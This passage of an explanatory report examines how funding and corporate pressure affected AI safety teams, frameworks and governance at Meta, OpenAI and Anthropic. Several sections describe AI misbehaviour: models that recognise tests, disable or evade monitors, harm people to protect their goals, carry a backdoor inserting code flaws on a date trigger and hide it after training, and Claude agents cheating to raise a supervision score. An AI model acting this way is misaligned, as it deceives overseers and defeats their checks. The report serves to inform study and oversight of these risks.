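Both accounts could be partly true. Meta approved 180 studies, so it didn't ban the subject, but the researchers complained mostly that lawyers limited what they could ask and write down. The count of 180 would include studies in which researchers avoided the most dangerous questions.

A judge in Washington, D.C., gave the researchers' account some support in October 2025. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to young users and wanted messages between the company's lawyers and its researchers. Such messages are normally confidential, but courts make an exception when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception, finding that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce Meta's liability. Meta said that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings.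 The ruling covered only the District's access to the messages and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

In another case, a study that Meta had stopped was later used against it in a lawsuit. In court papers made public in November 2025, lawyers for school districts described a 2020 Meta project in which people gave up Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs said that it had buried the result. Meta said that it had stopped because the method was flawed.

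Juries then ruled against Meta twice in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had misled people about children's safety on its platforms and imposed penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Neither jury had to decide whether Meta suppressed research. But the verdicts, and the settlement of up to $18.6 billion that Meta reached with attorneys general in August, increased the financial risk of keeping damaging studies.

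This mechanism probably threatens responsible AI work more than long-horizon research. A study of lonely teenagers who talk to a chatbot concerns people who can sue now, while an interpretability paper on a future system concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Long-horizon research could become as threatened if a model causes serious damage after a company's own researchers have warned about it. Investor-funded labs can be sued too, but Meta has billions of users and a long record of disputes over harm to them.

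### A safety framework, rewritten

In February 2025, Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote that it wanted to concentrate on those rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks". Meta published the second version on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from the new division.

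| | First version, February 2025 | Second version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who approves a launch | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
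| Safety reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each major release |

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The company looks for two failures that could lead to it. Meta may become unable to judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. It may also become unable to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to avoid them. Alignment researchers at other labs have studied these problems for years.

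The rules for high and critical risk changed less than their labels, which look much weaker in the new version. Under both versions, Meta must hold back a dangerous model until it has reduced the risk to moderate, and can then continue. The second version also covers models that could be dangerous while Meta is still developing them. But Meta is inconsistent about the standard for continuing to develop a critical-risk model. In one place it requires "acceptable levels" of risk, which it doesn't define, and in another it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

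Meta may have made some of the new promises more because of the law than because of its own priorities. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The second version of Meta's framework covers all three. If the law is the main reason, this part of Meta's safety work should continue under a new leader, because Meta can't drop it without breaking the law.

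### Safety reports for the Muse models

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day Muse Spark launched, Meta said it had tested the model extensively and found that the model lacked the autonomy to escape human control. The full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. A version of the model that coordinates several agents on hard problems has its own report.

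Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed in July and is more than 100 pages long. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons and could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity. It released the model after concluding that the safeguards had reduced both risks to "moderate or lower".

The report also compares the new model with the first Muse Spark. Attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests succeeded 25.2% of the time with the first version and 0.5% with the new one. On Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether an AI agent will harm people to protect itself or its goals, the score fell from 47.7 to 1.1, where lower is safer. By then, the first version had been powering Meta's assistant for three months. Meta had judged the risk of that version escaping control acceptable because it considered the model too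 limited to do serious damage, not because the model behaved well.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The new model's score on a test of how well it understands its own situation also rose, from 29.3 to 55.1. Such a model may be better at noticing when it is being tested, so some of its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

Google DeepMind created the situational awareness test, and Anthropic created Agentic Misalignment. Meta could use both because the other labs had published their research. This is good for the safety of Meta's models, but it also gives the company less reason to pay for its own long-horizon research. A company that relies on its competitors' research will have fewer tests to use if those competitors publish less.

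Meta released its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026 with a shorter model card. The company could not rule out high risk from chemical and biological misuse before applying safeguards, and rated the risk remaining afterward as moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta called its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It also said a fuller safety report would follow "soon", so customers had the models before outsiders could examine the full evidence, as with the first Muse Spark.

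### Who does the safety work now

Many of Meta's current safety staff probably arrived with the Scale AI deal. According to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg invested in Scale to get Wang and the best people from its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Labs. Summer Yue, who had worked at Scale, was the contact for the first Muse report. Two teams produced the July report, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and one for AI security. The count of five safety staff in 2025 is therefore almost certainly out of date, although Meta has not published a new one.

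Under the second framework, a director of alignment and risk runs the assessments, and the chief AI officer must provide enough people, money and compute for first-rate work. Few companies make written promises about safety compute, but Meta's doesn't specify an amount, which makes it even vaguer than OpenAI's promise of 20%.

The director reports to Wang, the chief AI officer, who must also approve each launch. Meta does not give the director a clear right to stop a launch that Wang wants. Wang also leads the effort to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so withholding approval would delay his own model. The board oversees compliance, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect it.

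### What profits explain

Meta was profitable throughout. The table uses the last quarter that had ended before each cut.

| Cut | People | Revenue, compared with a year earlier | Operating profit for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | About two dozen, most reassigned | Down 1% | $8.4 billion |
| Responsible AI, November 2023 | Not published, reassigned | Up 23% | $13.7 billion |
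| FAIR and other AI groups, October 2025 | About 600 job cuts | Up 26% | $20.5 billion |

Cost cutting is a plausible explanation only for the first case. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. But at $500,000 a person, the team would have cost only $12 million a year, which Meta earned in operating profit about every three hours. Financial pressure explains why managers had to make cuts, but their priorities determined which teams they cut.

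Meta made the later cuts while its business was growing quickly. It could afford to keep the staff but preferred to spend the money on other people. If the 600 people who lost their jobs in 2025 cost $1 million each a year, the $14.3 billion that Meta had just spent on Scale AI would have paid them for nearly 24 years. Kan and colleagues point out that Meta was also offering some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

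The product race explains these two cuts much better. In 2023 Meta moved its responsible AI staff to the group building its competitor to ChatGPT. In 2025 it cut FAIR but spared the people building its next models. The race can't explain the closure of Responsible Innovation, which happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Scepticism about catastrophic risk is a harder explanation to test. LeCun, Meta's most prominent scientist until 2025, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." That view may explain why Meta never built a large alignment group. It does not explain the closures well, because both teams worked on present harms, which sceptics of catastrophic risk usually consider more urgent.

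Meta's leaders now speak very differently. In November 2026 Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, and he called work on safety and alignment "extremely urgent", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also took credit for delaying a Muse launch by months. Executives have reasons to sound careful, but Meta added loss of control to its framework and began publishing long safety reports within a year of his arrival. The new California law and Meta's more capable models could also explain much of that change.

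Meta's finances are the least convincing explanation for the changes in its safety work. The company cut FAIR and split up the Responsible AI team when it had plenty of spare cash, and expanded its safety testing in the year its free cash flow turned negative. Most of that expansion was safety work for model releases, which a company launching several powerful models a year would need anyway. Meta has not yet shown that it will fund safety research that isn't required for a launch.

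## OpenAI's safety teams under investor funding

Meta cut research teams in years when it had money to spare. OpenAI has also closed safety teams, and critics often blame its investors because it has depended on them for most of its history. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how an investor's money could affect a team of 20 researchers whom the investor has probably never met.

### How investors' money reaches a research team

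The price of a lab's shares in each funding round depends on how fast investors expect the lab to grow. If they value a lab at 20 times its yearly revenue, a product that adds $500 million in yearly revenue adds $10 billion to the lab's value. If the lab sells a tenth of itself in the next round, the product lets it raise $1 billion more. A safety finding that delays the launch until after the round costs the lab that $1 billion, even if customers would buy as much of the product later.

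Employees have a similar interest, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, and the price is based on its latest valuation. In this example, an employee who owns 0.01% of the lab gains $1 million from the product. By August 2026 OpenAI had bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Safety researchers may own the same kind of shares, so they too can lose money when they recommend a delay.

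An investor that supplies compute has more power than one that supplies only cash, because a company can spend several months looking for new funding but can't replace its chips in a week. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main cloud provider.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He had his job back by the following Wednesday.

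Later reporting suggested that the directors believed Altman had misled them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He allegedly gave one director the false impression that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted to remove a third, Helen Toner. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The dispute was about whether the board could trust Altman and does not appear to have been about a particular safety budget.

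Microsoft, Thrive Capital and several other investors wanted Altman back, as did most employees. On the Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and any colleagues who followed them. In a letter, about 95% of the staff threatened to accept the offer unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, but they would get that price only if the sale went ahead. Venture investors could have lost almost everything they had invested, since an AI lab is worth little without its researchers. Microsoft had less to lose because it already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and was ready to hire the people who made it.

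The revolt has other plausible explanations besides money. The board barely explained its decision, so employees who might have supported it had little reason to. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Once most employees had signed the letter, refusing meant standing apart from nearly all their colleagues. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter three days later and said he regretted his part in the decision.

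People with similar financial interests also behaved differently. Transformer found that Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, all known for their concern about AI safety, did not appear to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Kokotajlo later said that he had given up his shares to be free to criticise the company. Four people are too few to prove much, but their choices suggest that beliefs as well as financial interests influenced what employees did.

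Microsoft's influence is easier to establish. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them all and had the chips they needed to keep working. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop his staff from leaving. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and after the crisis it received only a non-voting observer's role, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

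Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats that week, though no safety team lost its funding. Sutskever's absence afterwards left the Superalignment team without its most powerful advocate.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI started Superalignment, its team for controlling superhuman AI, in July 2023 and planned for it to run for four years. Leike said in an August 2023 interview that the team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year. The team received far less than the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised.

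People began leaving well before OpenAI closed the team. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had left by mid-May 2024, including two whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking information. One of the two, Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. Ten people, not counting administrators and communications staff, had contributed to a December 2023 post announcing the team's grants to outsiders, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI.

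Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. That Friday OpenAI said it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over its alignment research but left for Anthropic in August. Leike had already gone there to lead a team working on much the same problems, so some of the research continued at another investor-funded lab. The staff who remained at OpenAI kept studying how to supervise and monitor advanced models, but the company no longer had a separate team for this work with its own leaders and a four-year goal.

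### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2024 its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the team would close. He wanted to publish more freely than he could at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size. The team's economists moved to a group under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage also arranged to transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment.

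OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted until February 2026, when the company moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist" but had left the company by August, ETV Bharat reports.

Despite its name, Mission Alignment probably did little technical alignment research. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission, and TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, described its job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. Closing it was therefore a small loss for long-horizon research but a bigger one for Brundage's former projects, which needed a new team for the second time in 16 months.

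### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have outlasted all three teams. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023. It set out how to test whether models have dangerous abilities and how to decide what safeguards they need. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which had to send regular reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

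The second version, in April 2025, reduced the grades to two. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI also moved the risk of AI-powered persuasion from the framework to its other policies.

Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier promise not to release anything above medium risk. The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But the new rules replaced a fixed limit with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on this, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

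Another change lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A lab funded by a parent company could want such a clause just as much if it faced the same competition.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the new document omits the promise to stop developing a model further at the critical level. Breaking the governance framework can lead to penalties under California law, so its weaker promises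 are easier to enforce than the stronger ones in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI had also promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level. The group adds that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cyberattacks in September 2026 without first updating the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

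OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to lead preparedness work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody appears to have lost a job and that the two sides largely agree about the new arrangement. They disagree about whether specialists in separate teams still make up one team. Dividing the work by subject could make it easier to miss a danger that involves more than one subject, such as a model that uses its cyber skills to escape supervision.

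### Alignment research and three dismissals

OpenAI still employed researchers on long-horizon problems in late 2026, though estimates of its safety staff range from 15 to about 200, depending on who counts. Their work included testing for misaligned behaviour and measuring how well people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The company also supported outside research. It announced a $10 million grant programme alongside Superalignment's work in December 2023 and later contributed to the British-led Alignment Project.

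Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of these researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been investigating why reasoning in Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to protect this kind of monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety overseers, the three said they had acted within its norms and warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni said separately that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

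OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Neither account mentions money, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

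The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with the evaluator METR, but it did not. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot programme that places assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company. One of the three is Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. The arrangement gives outsiders more access but does not specify how freely employees may talk to them.

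### The Foundation's powers

The 2023 crisis started OpenAI's effort to change its legal structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain points out that the first proposal would have left the non-profit to run charitable programmes with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated for more than a year, and OpenAI gave the non-profit a much larger role in the October 2025 restructuring.

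The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the OpenAI Foundation's powers. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. When those directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model has met the company's own risk thresholds. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take the dispute to court in San Francisco.

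These powers protect the public from a dangerous launch better than they protect a research team. The agreement sets no minimum number of safety researchers or minimum share of compute. OpenAI could close its alignment teams without clearly breaching it, unless a court decided that the closure was itself a safety decision.

A less noticed clause requires the company to provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could probably use this clause to give the committee its own technical staff, or perhaps to support safety research. There is no public sign that it has done either. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no known staff for overseeing the company.

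The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay "two times", that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was approved, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, but he did not identify the models or the reasons for the delays. A company can also accept a short delay far more easily than the loss of its chief executive, so the committee's authority has not yet had a test as hard as the one in 2023.

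Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, which makes such a confrontation less likely. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He may be the second such director, if he stays off the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

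The Foundation's other job is giving money away. Its stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion at the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The $1 billion it promised to invest within a year is about 0.5% of the later value. Neither that sum nor the wider $25 billion commitment appears in the agreement with California, so both are voluntary promises. The two jobs can conflict, because the shares that fund the grants could lose value if a committee stops an important product.

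### Which closures look like funding pressure

| Team | People | Reason given | Where the people went | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | About 20 in August 2023 | Closer integration with other research | Other OpenAI teams, Anthropic and elsewhere | Low priority for compute, and the loss of Sutskever's support |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Not published | Its leader's departure | Other OpenAI teams | The leader's wish to work more freely |
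| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Seven | Routine reorganisation | Other OpenAI teams | Reorganisation |
| Preparedness, July 2026, disputed | Not published | Streamlining before a flotation, in press accounts | Separate subject leads under the head of safety | Possibly pressure to prepare for investors |

A cash shortage does not appear to have caused any of these closures. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion about three weeks before Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness. Assuming $1 million a person, the seven members of Mission Alignment cost $7 million a year, and OpenAI spent about 1,000 times that on its 2026 share buyback.

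Pressure to show growth is a more plausible explanation, especially for Superalignment, which lost out on chips while OpenAI was racing to improve its products. Investors also contributed indirectly by helping to restore Altman, after which the team lost Sutskever's support. But Google and Microsoft had similar problems without needing a funding round. Google's researchers described a similar contest for chips, and Microsoft broke up its ethics team in its hurry to release OpenAI's models. Competition for customers is enough to explain much of what happened to Superalignment, though the need to raise money probably made OpenAI compete harder.

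The Preparedness reorganisation has the most direct reported link to investors. Constantin writes that OpenAI described it as streamlining before going public, but the company disputes that the team closed. Meta and Microsoft also moved safety specialists into other groups, though both had already been publicly traded for years.

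## Anthropic's safety commitments as it grew

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They left in 2020, years before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, to build a company that put safety first. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has depended on investors' money, so its record helps show how far committed founders can protect research from the pressures that come with it.

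### Why a safety company sells AI

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models and can't rely on theory alone, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Those systems cost billions of dollars to train, so a lab that wants its own has to find investors and customers.

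A lab that sells AI to pay for safety research has to keep building stronger models to stay competitive and keep its customers, and each new model gives competitors a reason to hurry. In *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, published in The Business Times, Reuters identified the same problem in Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected ways.

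The founders' argument is strongest for research on the inner workings of the best models. Outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model, but they usually can't inspect its internal numbers or change how it is trained. Open models such as Google's Gemma allow both, but they are weaker. Theoretical work often doesn't need a frontier model. The argument is therefore a better case for having some safety researchers at frontier companies than for adding another competitor to the race.

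Selling AI gives Anthropic a commercial reason to care about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Advertisers on Google or Instagram have no such reason to care whether Google or Meta employs alignment researchers.

Anthropic's reputation probably helps it recruit as well. Jan Leike joined from OpenAI in 2024, and a quarter of the people who left Google DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic. But these incentives protect safety work on current models better than research on future ones. A bank that buys Claude wants it to follow instructions now, and wouldn't notice if Anthropic stopped studying how a far more capable model might hide its aims.

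### The promise to pause

In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the strength of its safeguards to the abilities of its models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would reach level 3, and Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. In a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the models improve faster than the safeguards.

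Some employees took the policy very seriously. A longtime critic of Anthropic recalled staff telling him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens.

Anthropic relaxed parts of the policy as its models approached the limits. In October 2024 it dropped a promise to define level 4 before training level 3 models. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that level 3 security had to stop, and days later it applied level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. But it adopted these expensive safeguards even though it wasn't sure the model needed them.

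Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work, and a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards deal with them.

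Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop on its own while competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The point about research follows from Anthropic's founding argument that safety research requires frontier models, since a lab that stopped building them could no longer do the work it was founded to do.

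However, the new condition removes most of the promise's force. If two labs are in a close race, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous its model. A lab far ahead would have to consider pausing, but it would also lose the least by doing so. Transformer ran the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and it is now at least more honest about what it would do.

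Investors' money may have contributed to the change by giving the company more to lose from a pause. By November 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, according to Observer. That was almost 90 times its value when it first made the promise.

### An outside review of one risk report

The Risk Reports now have to provide much of the protection that the pause was supposed to provide, so their quality matters. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed one section of the February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development.

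METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR added that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it, and that Anthropic's argument didn't cover this possibility.

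If 15 randomly chosen employees answered a survey and none thought the model could do their job, as many as 18% of all employees could still think so, at 95% confidence. Even a perfectly worded survey of that size couldn't rule out a sizeable minority who had seen something worrying.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had emerged since Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with a poor argument. Relying on such an argument would be much more dangerous with a model closer to the limit.

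Anthropic deserves some credit for the review. It gave METR non-public material, and METR published its criticisms and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. However, because Opus 4.6 was already in use, METR could influence the next report but not the decision to release the model.

### The research that has lasted

Anthropic has sustained two long-term research programmes for years. Chris Olah, a co-founder, leads the interpretability team. In 2024 the team found millions of recurring patterns inside a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions. The team later developed ways to trace how such patterns combine as a model produces an answer.

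Anthropic had found these patterns with sparse autoencoders, a method that Google DeepMind has largely dropped. Anthropic's continued use of the method is good evidence that its safety commitments are durable, but weaker evidence that the money was well spent, since DeepMind may have been right to drop it.

The alignment science team sometimes deliberately builds misbehaving models to test whether training can fix them. In 2023 Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude with a public goal of being helpful and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, Vox reported. He wanted to know whether ordinary training on human judgements would remove the private goal. Kaplan warned him against assuming the training would fail.

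Hubinger's team published results from similar models in January 2024. Some wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one kind of training taught models to hide it better. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish the finding, because it sells models that go through much the same training.

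A result from April 2026 takes up a problem that Leike's team had worked on at OpenAI. To imitate people supervising AI more capable than themselves, researchers let a weak model teach a stronger one, then measure how much of the stronger model's ability they recover:

(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and c is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. Anthropic's nine Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between w and c, and its human researchers closed 23%. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the agents' method would bring the strong model to 79.4% and the humans' method would bring it to 64.6%.

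Some of the agents tried to cheat. One ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose whichever answer was most common. The best method produced no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The agents were very good at raising a score, but this helps safety only if the score measures the right thing and someone catches the cheating.

According to Observer, Leike still led alignment science in November 2025. Kaplan guided the company's long-term research and oversaw the development of its models, so safety researchers had a senior manager who understood their work but also had to deliver the next Claude. John Schulman left about six months after joining from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic does not seem to have published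 the size of either programme. Safety's share of its publications has fallen, perhaps because its product teams publish more.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's formal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic says in its prospectus that its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's directors have a stricter formal duty, because they must ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions, while Anthropic relies more on who holds the votes.

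| Holder | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters |
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | Cast 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the other directors | Can't use the share to elect or remove the Trust's directors |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Vote on certain limited matters with Class E shares | Lose these votes when the founders' share expires |
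| Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including the public | Cast the other 49.9% of votes on ordinary matters | Can't outvote the founders |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Own non-voting Class N shares | Have no vote unless the law requires one |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express. If they disagree, any four can direct all 50.1%. Olah, the head of interpretability, is one of the seven founders, so he has a say in controlling the company, and no safety researcher at Alphabet or Meta has comparable power.

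The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees wanted to stop a launch he supported, they could ask their four directors to block it, and replace them if they refused. The new majority could then stop the launch or dismiss him.

As Mowshowitz pointed out, the founders could respond by overruling the Trust with employees' help. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had no formal vote but defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and also have votes.

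If the founders want to delay a model, they can outvote public shareholders who want it released. The structure is much less reliable when the founders themselves want to release a model quickly.

The independence of the Trust's majority is also in some doubt. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving directors appointed by the Trust a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust really elects a majority and answered, "Kinda." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither is an AI safety researcher.

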